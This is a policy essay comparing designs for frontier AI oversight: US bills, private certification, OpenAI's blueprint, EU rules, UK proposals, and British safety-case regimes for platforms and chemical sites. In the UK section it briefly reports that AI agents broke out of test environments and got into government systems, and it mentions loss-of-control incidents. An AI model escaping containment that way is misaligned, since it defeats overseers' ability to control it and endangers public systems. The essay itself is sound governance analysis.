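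The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a verifier honest, but unless there is a catastrophe, the threat works only if somebody notices that a lenient verifier has passed a weak protocol. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check the first, but would need capable staff to know when to order one and which to believe if the two disagreed. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single definition and provides no money for the office beyond fees that pay for a register of developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for this. According to King, an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI a part in the scheme and authorised $100 million a year for it.

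The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, verifiers might refuse the work, since liability for one catastrophe could bankrupt them. Developers get no such immunity, so victims could still sue the company that built the model.

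Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set standards for AI developers. A developer that met a body's standards would receive a certificate protecting it from claims for damages when customers misused its models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct.

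Ball's plan gives certifiers much of the judgement that SB 1047 would have left to courts. If a certifier accepted a week-long filter test and an attacker then got past the filter and killed people, the certificate would usually defeat a negligence claim against the developer. The victims would bear the loss from the certifier's mistake. In exchange, the developer would get a firm answer before release.

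Participation would depend on how much developers fear being sued. A company with few assets, or one whose leaders think a catastrophe is impossible, has little reason to seek the protection, even though it may be the company that most needs checking.

In two other designs, government makes the judgement itself. Under OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, the government would evaluate a model before release. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models.

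### What is judged

The FRONTIER Act requires a judgement of adequacy only for "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, must publish a protocol, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that it did. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. Other companies that train models above the computing threshold only have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.

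King defends these tiers because checking adherence is much less work than judging adequacy. But he points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before earning anything. It would not count as "large", so it would need neither a verifier nor a protocol. He would let either revenue or spending trigger the strictest duties. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve.

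The government would have some influence over the protocols of developers that have no IVO. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for protocols within 180 days, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office says developers would have to meet them. A rule that every protocol must contain capability thresholds, for instance, would expose an obvious omission without anyone having to judge the whole protocol.

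The IVO's task is much harder, partly because the bill defines acceptable risk relative to a model's benefits. Two models with the same dangerous abilities and the same filter could receive different verdicts if one were expected to benefit medicine more. Knowing how to tell whether a filter will resist attack does not help an engineer judge a model's medical value.

Private auditing may begin before Congress acts. A White House accord of September 2026 gives developers until 31 December to hire auditors. A developer could meet that deadline before anyone had examined its protocol, so the first findings may come later. The deadline matters less than whether auditors may judge if a protocol is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. The accord is also easier to abandon than a statute would be.

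### When the judgement comes

An IVO would report at least every six months, but companies release new models more often than that, so a model could come out between reports. The bill tries to deal with this by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the verifier concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because a model has shown a new ability. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment after an incident or a significant change to a model. A verifier could use its access to examine a model before release, but the developer would not have to wait for the examination to finish.

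The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the first licence went to a firm with room for clients. Even if licensing were quick, the first reports would be about eighteen months away. The duty might never begin if, as the Institute for Security and Technology argues, the methods for judging severe risks do not yet exist. An official who applied the bill's test strictly might then find nobody to license, and the alternative would be to license firms whose methods nobody had shown to work.

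Judging after release lets the reviewer use evidence from real attacks and accidents. The FRONTIER Act would improve on the state laws here by requiring developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. An attack that got past a filter but didn't lead to a weapon would still not count as an incident, though a verifier could find it in the developer's records. Outsiders would learn less, because the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress would contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents.

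OpenAI's blueprint has the government evaluate models before release, which is the better time to find a fault if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act covers dangers that arise earlier, because a verifier must also assess the risks of a developer's internal use of its models.

### What silence means

OpenAI's blueprint sets a deadline for the evaluation, and the developer can go ahead if the evaluators have not finished by then. This removes one of the main objections to approval, that an agency without enough experts will hold up models for months. However, a shortage of experts then weakens the check instead of delaying the release. Evaluators would probably fall behind when several companies had models ready at once, which is also when those companies would be tempted to hurry because of competition.

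A deadline can also reward a developer for being unhelpful. If the clock starts when the developer announces a model, the developer can hand the model over late or document it poorly and wait for time to run out. Starting the clock only when the government accepts the developer's notice, as S. 5616 did, gives the developer a reason to send complete material. But it also lets a slow agency delay the start.

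Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that is late risks its licence, but the developer keeps its right to release models. Restrictions also lapse if the government does not act. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a dangerous model in an emergency, the first order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding that the danger still exists.

A developer waiting for a certificate under Ball's plan could also release its model, but it would have no protection from lawsuits until the certificate arrived. A slow certifier would therefore leave its clients unprotected for longer, but it could not keep their models off the market the way a slow licensing agency could under the MONITOR Act.

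### What the judge can do

If an IVO tells a developer, for example, to test its filter for a month instead of a week, the July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a tight timetable for what follows. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer must send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

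The developer might reply that it will keep the week-long test, and it is not clear that this would break the law. The bill lets a court fine a developer for not hiring a verifier, refusing it access, not replying on time or misrepresenting the facts, but its list of violations does not include ignoring the verifier's advice. One sentence refers to "corrective action obligations", and the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so regulations or a court might require the developer to act on the advice. Otherwise, a developer could keep an inadequate test as long as it answered its verifier on time. The public would still learn that a licensed expert had found a problem, unless the developer was able to redact the finding.

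Representative Lori Trahan's revision of November 2026 adds corrective orders, which deal with this gap. If the verifier recommended a month of testing, the government could order it, and a developer that refused would be breaking the law. The verifier would still do most of the technical work, but officials would have to decide whether to back it when the developer disagreed. The government would therefore need more expertise than the July bill assumed. The developer could also keep using the weak test until the order came.

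The revision also leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and its official summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* had criticised the July version for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting route matters in a system built on private verifiers, because an employee may be the first to know that the company has misled a verifier.

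The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power under the July bill covers the development, release and internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase broadly, as any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. A very capable model with a weak filter might meet the literal definition even if no attack was coming, but a court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

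The Secretary could make an emergency order conditional on particular safeguards, for example by suspending a model until its filter passed a month-long test. This would be rather like a corrective order, except that the Secretary would have to justify it again every 90 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, with a decision due within 30 days, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. Courts could not normally review the first, provisional order until a final one replaced it. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million a day, ten times the penalty for breaking a protocol, and anyone who broke one wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

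The same section would bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if one tried. That partly answers the senators who asked in August 2026 what process the administration was using to restrict access to advanced models. To hold back a model for this reason, officials would have to put their evidence in writing and tell Congress within three days.

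The EU already has a system in which the developer files its protocol and the regulator can demand changes. Developers that sign the code of practice give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and normally a report on each covered model by the time of release. They do not have to wait for the office to accept either document, much as the operator of a major chemical site in Britain files a safety report without needing formal acceptance. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion,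 far more than any of the American state penalties for a single violation. The Commission can use these powers when a protocol is inadequate as well as when a developer fails to follow it, but they protect the public only if AI Office staff read the documents closely and are willing to act.

OpenAI's blueprint gives the evaluator no power to block a release, but a bad result could still have consequences. A developer that released a model after officials had told it that a week-long test was useless would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. In California, it would also find it harder to claim in good faith that its safeguards kept catastrophic risk low. The government would know which models to worry about, so it could prepare hospitals or warn the owners of vulnerable computer systems. These effects depend on the developer caring about lawsuits or its reputation,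 and are weakest for a company that expects to fail unless it releases the model. If the blueprint were combined with emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act, officials would already have an evaluation when they decided whether to use those powers.

### The designs compared

The table compares these designs on the five choices, then lists what each would fix and what new problem it would create. It leaves out the White House accord, whose deadline applies only to hiring auditors.

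| | FRONTIER Act | Ball's private certification | OpenAI's blueprint | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A licensed private verifier, chosen by the developer | A licensed private body, if the developer opts in | The government | The AI Office |
| What is judged | Adequacy for very large developers; adherence for large ones too | Whether the developer meets the private body's standards | The model | The protocol, the model and compliance with the law |
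| When | At least every six months, plus yearly audits | Before the developer gains protection from lawsuits | Before release | At any time after filing |
| If the judge is silent | The developer proceeds | The developer proceeds without protection | The developer proceeds after the deadline | The developer proceeds |
| What the judge can do | July: recommend changes, with emergency orders from the Secretary; November: corrective orders as well | Refuse or withdraw the certificate | Report its findings | Require changes, restrict or recall a model; fines |
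| Gap it closes | Under publication, no one with authority judges adequacy | Under publication, a developer gets no firm answer before release | Under publication, the government need not see a model before release | Under publication, no one can order a stronger protocol |
| Gap it opens | Developers can shop for a lenient verifier | Victims pay for a certifier's mistakes, and risky firms can stay out | A developer can release a model that failed, or wait out the clock | A weak protocol stands until officials act |

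## Proposals for a frontier AI law in the United Kingdom

The British government promised binding rules for frontier developers in 2024, and in December 2026 it still had no bill. AISI, the government institute that tests frontier models, depends on companies agreeing to give it access. If it found that a competent attacker could bypass a new model's filter in ten days, it could warn the company and ministers, but no frontier AI law would allow anyone to delay the release.

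### How the promised bill failed to arrive

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto promising binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for a session of Parliament, repeated the aim that month but did not name a bill. In January 2025 ministers told a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and they would soon consult on binding rules for those companies, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

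That December an MP was still asking for a timetable, and also asked whether the bill would make companies evaluate frontier models before release, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. By the following spring ministers were defending a different approach. Asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied in writing in April 2026 that the government preferred to regulate nearly all AI "at the point of use", and that AISI's role was to build up evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this approach, for example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices. Like Lorica's industry-by-industry approach, it leaves general-purpose models without an obvious regulator.

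The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. On 20 May an MP asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, given that even Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, wanted compulsory vetting of models before release (Westminster Brief). The Guardian reported on 18 September that the government's work on compulsory pre-release testing had lapsed. Five days later Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

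### What developers would submit, and to whom

Others have made their own proposals, which differ in whether a protocol written by the developer would have any legal role.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed in 2025 that Britain set up a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. Under principles-based regulation, the law sets broad goals and firms decide how to meet them. British financial regulation already works partly this way. A bank must conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence, and the regulator can act against a bank that fails to do so, even if no detailed rule covers its conduct. An AI principle might require developers to keep dangerous abilities out of the hands of malicious users. Each developer would then choose how to test its filters, and the regulator would decide whether, for example,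 a week of testing satisfied the principle.

Under this principle, the developer writes the protocol and an official judges whether it is adequate, which is most of what Braithwaite wanted. The principle is also close to SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, with a specialist regulator in place of a court. But it does not by itself require developers to wait for approval. Under the same principle, Parliament could require the regulator's approval before a developer acts on its protocol, or let the developer proceed and have the regulator intervene later.

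ControlAI, a campaign group, wants more control in advance and favours licensing, so a developer would need permission to go ahead. AISI would become an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models, and companies whose models passed certain thresholds of computing power and general ability would have to comply with rigorous safety protocols. When a regulator enforces its own standards through licences, the quality of a developer's protocol matters mainly as evidence. The group points out that the government has already promised to make AISI a statutory body, but Parliament can put a research institute on a statutory footing without giving it power over anybody.

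*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, recommends a narrow bill on frontier safety and an independent AISI that is explicitly not a regulator. AISI would support outside assessments of models and of whether developers' safety practices are adequate. The bill would leave thresholds, requirements, evaluation metrics, rules on model access and reporting formats to later decisions, and the government could bring its duties into force in stages. This flexibility is useful when models change every few months, but MPs would be voting for a framework without knowing how strict it would be. The question of whether a regulator should approve developers' safety protocols would be left to whoever fills in the details.

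Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has the longest-standing bill. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 and again in 2025, and in June 2026 he opened a Lords debate on the case for legislation across all sectors (Parallel Parliament (2026)). His bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to let auditors accredited by the Authority examine their processes and systems, and those that train models would have to give it a record of the third-party data they used. Developers would not have to submit a safety protocol or wait for approval. An accredited auditor might well notice that a week-long filter test was too short, but the bill covers firms that use AI recruitment tools as well as developers such as OpenAI, and it is much more concerned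 with ordinary uses of AI than with catastrophic risk.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also asked for a wide-ranging law. In September 2026 its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", covering the whole supply chain from development to use (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)). A regulator with such a broad remit could approve frontier developers' safety protocols, but it would have many other duties.

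### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The most detailed official case for a frontier AI law is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Byrne's committee of eleven MPs from three parties. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommends how to close each. Four bear directly on approval: Britain has no definition of acceptable risk, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

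The committee holds that a government accountable to Parliament, rather than companies, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards are needed. At present, a developer decides both the risk threshold, meaning what its model must be able to do before extra protection applies, and how much protection is enough. Approval of protocols would let an official reject those decisions. The committee's principle goes further because it would require the government to make them itself.

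This is Braithwaite's fixed limit on coal dust applied to AI, but nobody can measure AI risk the way they can measure coal dust. People don't even agree on what to measure. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Ministers could still set limits on things that can be observed. They might require, for instance, that no model on sale in Britain give a novice working instructions for a known biological weapon after experts have spent a month trying to extract them. That would be a rule about tests, written by the government, and it would be difficult to keep current.

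Safety evidence submitted before release would concern a particular model, so unlike a protocol, it could show what happened when the developer ran the filter test it had promised. An independent verifier would check that evidence. If the developer claims that the filter makes the model safe to release, the verifier would have to judge whether the filter is adequate, as well as whether the developer followed its protocol.

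The power to halt deployment addresses disagreements that voluntary testing cannot resolve. The committee observes that cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Today, if AISI concludes that a filter is useless and the developer disagrees after looking at the same results, the developer's view prevails.

Together, these four changes would go further than approving developers' own protocols. The state would set the acceptable level of risk, see evidence for each model and be able to stop a model's release. If developers had to wait for officials to accept their evidence before releasing a model, Britain would be licensing models, as the MONITOR Act would in America. If developers only had to submit the evidence, and officials had to act to stop a release, the arrangement would resemble the EU's. That would be weaker than approval of protocols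 in one respect, because a model would go ahead if officials did nothing.

Several of the other gaps concern matters that a check at release would miss. The committee lists missing controls on training, containment and the internal use of models. These controls matter after a year in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The committee also lists weak safeguards for irreversible release, mainly the publication of model weights. A power to halt is of little use there unless officials can use it before the release. The remaining gaps are the lack of compulsory incident reporting, adequate liability, whistleblower protection and legal powers to get access to models. American state laws already cover incident reporting, and California's protects whistleblowers.

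The committee does not expect any one law to be enough and thinks further measures may be necessary, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, this duty could apply to a developer that faithfully followed an approved protocol but still hurt people. Any British bill would have to settle whether approval should count as a defence in such cases, as a certificate would under Ball's plan.

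### The objection to acting alone

For a few days it looked as though the government might accept much of this. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AISI had written to him the day before to warn that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He set out four principles, including independent verification, under which experts, perhaps working inside the companies, could check whether developers are managing risks effectively. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report, but Burnham had offered them as the start of a conversation about global guardrails ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and had not promised a bill.

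Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He worried that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also argued that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules. His reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

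Constantin also relays a narrower fear among officials, that AISI might lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator. Early access is valuable because it helps the government learn what a model can do before criminals find out. Two OpenAI tools, for example, needed only five hours to beat AISI's most difficult hacking test.

Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever a company built it. The EU's AI Act and British law on imported cars both work this way. Reynolds also overstates the shortage of companies to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. His concern that such a company might leave Britain, or launch its new models everywhere else first, is harder to answer.

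In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it said it would withhold a new image-capable Llama model from the EU, a much larger market than Britain. The dispute was mainly about data protection, but it shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product from hundreds of millions of people. The American states are a less useful comparison. Developers have not abandoned California, but it is hard to run an American technology company without operating there, and California's law does not make developers wait for approval.

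The risk to Britain's access would depend on what the law demanded. A developer that has written a protocol for California and sent an unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office could send the same document to London at almost no extra cost. It is hard to imagine a company giving up British customers to avoid that. A duty to wait for approval would carry a greater risk, because a three-month delay is a large part of a model's commercial life. Reynolds's objection is weak against publication or filing and strongest against the licensing that ControlAI wants. Its strength against protocol approval lies somewhere between, since a developer with an approved protocol could release its next model without a new British decision.

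Even a temporary loss of access to new models would harm Britain. The committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, though Britain would forgo only part of that if it had to use slightly older models. The harm to security might be worse. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. If foreign attackers could use a new model while British companies waited for permission to defend themselves with it, the delay would add to the danger it was meant to reduce.

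A British refusal would also do little about models that anyone can download. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, and that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. Reynolds is right on this point. A law could restrict lawful use in Britain, but the lack of a British licence would not deter somebody planning a biological attack. For a country in Britain's position, the information a law produces may be more useful than the veto, because officials can use that information to prepare even for models they cannot block.

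The fear for AISI's access is reasonable, but that access is currently voluntary and already unreliable. The committee stresses that cooperation does not guarantee access to new models. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. A legal right of access would solve some of these problems, but Parliament could hardly make an American company hand over an unfinished model it had no plans to sell in Britain. AISI would still need goodwill to get access to such models, which is one reason for keeping it separate from any regulator.

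Ministers would prefer an international agreement, and few of their critics object to one. The committee is collecting evidence on a global convention for 2027, and Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wants testing before release to become the norm. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails, but needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham said that people at the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that things were accelerating without guardrails and that somebody needed to intervene. A company may sincerely want intervention and still prefer a rule that binds all its rivals to one that applies only in Britain.

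Britain could prepare an approval regime without being the first country to enforce one. Parliament could pass the powers now and let ministers bring the more burdensome ones into force later, as the Tony Blair Institute's staged bill would allow. It could also let a regulator rely on decisions made abroad, as the British medicines regulator already does with drugs approved by the American or European authorities. If Congress passed one of the bills now before it, developers would already have prepared evidence for the US government, and would have little reason to avoid Britain if its regulator accepted the same evidence. Until then, a British regulator would have to make its own assessments, for a market that developers could delay entering without losing much.

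## How offshore, major-hazard and nuclear regulators judge an operator's safety case

British regulators already judge companies' own accounts of how they will keep oil platforms, chemical plants and nuclear reactors safe, but the effect of that judgement differs by industry. An offshore operator may not start work until the regulator accepts its safety case. For a large chemical site, the regulator sends the operator its conclusions without formally accepting the account, but must stop the site operating if its precautions are seriously inadequate. A nuclear operator needs a licence for its site and further permission at stages the regulator chooses.

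A safety case concerns a particular installation, so judging one is more like licensing a model than approving a protocol. But it also describes how the company finds hazards, supervises contractors and audits itself, as a protocol might, and it stays in force for years while the work goes on.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, switched on a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Flammable liquid escaped and its vapour exploded. The firefighting water pumps did not start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha, whose gas pipelines later burst in the heat. The disaster killed 167 men.

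Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. He found that the platform's system of work permits had broken down, and that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal it. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them. Operators of chemical sites onshore had been writing safety reports since the 1980s, but Cullen wanted the offshore regulator to decide whether to accept each case. He also wanted to move offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. From the end of November 1995, no existing platform could operate without an accepted safety case.

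### Offshore: the operator waits for acceptance

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. A company planning a new production platform first sends the regulator a design notification, early enough to act on any comments it receives in the next three months. This lets the regulator object to a dangerous layout while the platform is still being designed. The regulator must reply even if it has no comments.

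In the safety case, the operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each accident would be, and taken or planned suitable measures. It must also show that its management system can keep the company within the law. The operator must submit the case at least six months before production starts, while the owner of a mobile drilling rig must do so at least three months before moving the rig into position. The regulator can shorten these periods, but it has no deadline for its decision, and if it does not answer, the installation stays idle. An operator can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, but the refusal stands during the appeal.

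For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State judge the case together, through a joint body that Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* calls the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. The operator must have an independent verifier check safety-critical equipment before the platform starts work and throughout its life, so the regulator does not have to examine every part itself. Verifiers may not examine anything they were responsible for, and the operator must record any reservations they express. The verifier reports to the operator, which must consider the reports before telling the regulator that its list of critical equipment and its maintenance plans are suitable. This resembles the FRONTIER Act's use of private verifiers, except that an official still decides whether the platform may operate.

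The operator must thoroughly review an accepted case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. Any "material change" to the case needs the regulator's acceptance, and the operator must normally submit the new version three months before making the change. Moving a production platform to a new location is a material change, but drilling a well never is. For most wells, the operator sends a notice 21 days before starting and may go ahead unless the regulator objects.

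Offshore law therefore combines two of the roles a government can take. The regulator must approve the overall safety case, but work on each well can go ahead unless the regulator objects. A frontier AI law could copy this by requiring approval of a developer's protocol and then three weeks' notice of each new model. The regulator would see every model before release. A shortage of staff at the regulator would not delay any release, but it could let a dangerous model through, as it could under OpenAI's blueprint.

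An operator commits a crime if it does not follow the safety procedures in its accepted case. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine with no stated limit. The operator has a defence if following the procedures would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the case. An AI statute would need a similar defence, because a developer might have to depart from its protocol during an attack.

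The operator must keep a copy of the case on the platform, where inspectors can compare it with what they find. Inspectors can order the operator to fix a problem by a set date or to stop a dangerous activity. The regulator can tell the operator to revise the case, but must give reasons and allow at least 28 days for the revision. If the regulator rejects the revision, it can suspend the whole case, which forces the platform to stop operating. Operators must also tell workers and contractors how to report safety concerns to the regulator in confidence.

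### As low as reasonably practicable

Operators in all three industries must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapse in an underground roadway. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when its burden is greater than the harm it is expected to prevent.

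HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. A worked example in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE guidance held by the association of British pipeline operators, is less obvious. A chemical plant has 25 years left to run. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The draft values preventing a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight injury at £11,000. Multiplying each by the number of casualties, the yearly chance and the 25 years gives:

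| | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,250,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £6,250 |
| Serious injuries | 40 × £140,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £1,400 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £11,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £550 |
| Total | | £8,200 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would spend up to £8,200 to remove the risk. Under the ALARP test it has to spend more. The example multiplies the figure by 10, to £82,000, because the explosion would be so deadly. A safety system costing £50,000 would therefore probably be compulsory, but the company could refuse one costing £200,000.

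No statute or court has fixed the multiplier. HSE has no formula, but its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends 10 for pipeline companies that have not set their own figure, and values preventing a death at about £2.5 million, adjusted for inflation.

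The answer depends on the estimated chance of an accident. If the explosion were ten times likelier, at 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm would be £82,000 and the limit about £820,000, so the company would have to buy the £200,000 system after all. According to the 2004 draft, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and an operator should not rely on a result that would be reversed if an input changed by that much.

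Inspectors use calculations like this only as a last resort. They usually begin with good practice, meaning the precautions that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, unions and specialists. An operator cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid following good practice, though it may use other measures that work at least as well. HSE also warns its staff not to treat a high standard as compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. Under the same rule, if one AI developer began testing its filters for a month, others would not have to do the same until the regulator had recognised a month of testing as good practice.

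Some risks are unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce them. HSE's upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below 1 in a million per year, an operator can usually satisfy the regulator by following established standards. These limits serve the same purpose as Braithwaite's fixed limit on coal dust, and the operator has discretion mainly over risks that fall between them.

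HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, summarises the test as two questions an operator should ask itself: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why has it not done it? A developer that tests a filter for a week would have to answer that it could test for a month. To justify stopping at a week, it would have to show that the cost of waiting another three weeks was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An offshore operator cannot count oil left in the ground during a delay as lost, because it can sell the oil later. A developer would have a better argument for counting delay as a loss, because rivals may overtake its model while it waits.

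The benefit of the longer test would be much harder to estimate. If reasonable estimates of how much it reduced the chance of a catastrophe differed by a factor of a hundred, the amount the developer had to spend would too. Still, the ALARP test is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, which has a verifier weigh all of a model's benefits against its risk. A British safety inspector mostly has to decide whether one more precaution is worth its cost, without putting a value on the whole industry.

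### Chemical sites: conclusions without acceptance

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) cover refineries, chemical plants and other sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Sites in the lower tier, which hold smaller quantities, must write and keep an accident prevention policy. Sites in the upper tier must also send a safety report to the regulator, normally HSE acting with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales.

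In the report, the operator must show that it has identified the possible major accidents, taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their effects, and prepared an emergency plan. The operator of a new site sends a report before construction and adds to it before operation. It may not begin either stage until it has received the regulator's conclusions, which the regulator must send within a "reasonable period". If the regulator doesn't respond, the operator has to wait, as the operator of an oil platform does. An existing site can normally keep running while officials read its revised report.

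Under COMAH, the regulator's conclusions do not have to be favourable for a site to open. The regulator must prohibit operation if the operator's precautions are "seriously deficient", and it may do so if the operator has not sent a required report on time. Otherwise the site can open with criticisms still to address. Offshore, the regulator can stop a platform because the proposed measures are merely "insufficient". If AI were regulated under the offshore rules, a regulator might keep a model off the market because a filter test was somewhat too short. Under COMAH, the developer could release the model and receive a letter asking for a longer test.

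Specialists divide the assessment between them. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists separate criteria for predicting accidents, process safety, mechanical engineering, electrical and control systems, human factors, the environment and emergency response. Under HSE's instructions to assessors, a mechanical engineer, for instance, looks for possible serious deficiencies and significant omissions and records the findings on a standard form. Under ALARP guidance that has since been withdrawn, the team then decided together whether the operator had made its case, and managers settled any disagreement.

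An undated example in HSE's *Charging for COMAH Activities* describes an oil refinery with about 350 employees that submitted a core volume and nine reports on individual installations. Assessing them took 996 units of HSE's time and 90 of the environment agency's. These units are probably hours, which would make the total about 145 working days. Braithwaite found that an innovative coal mine plan took up to 30 working days to assess. A frontier developer's protocol is much shorter than a refinery's safety report, but a full safety case for a model, with its test results, might not be.

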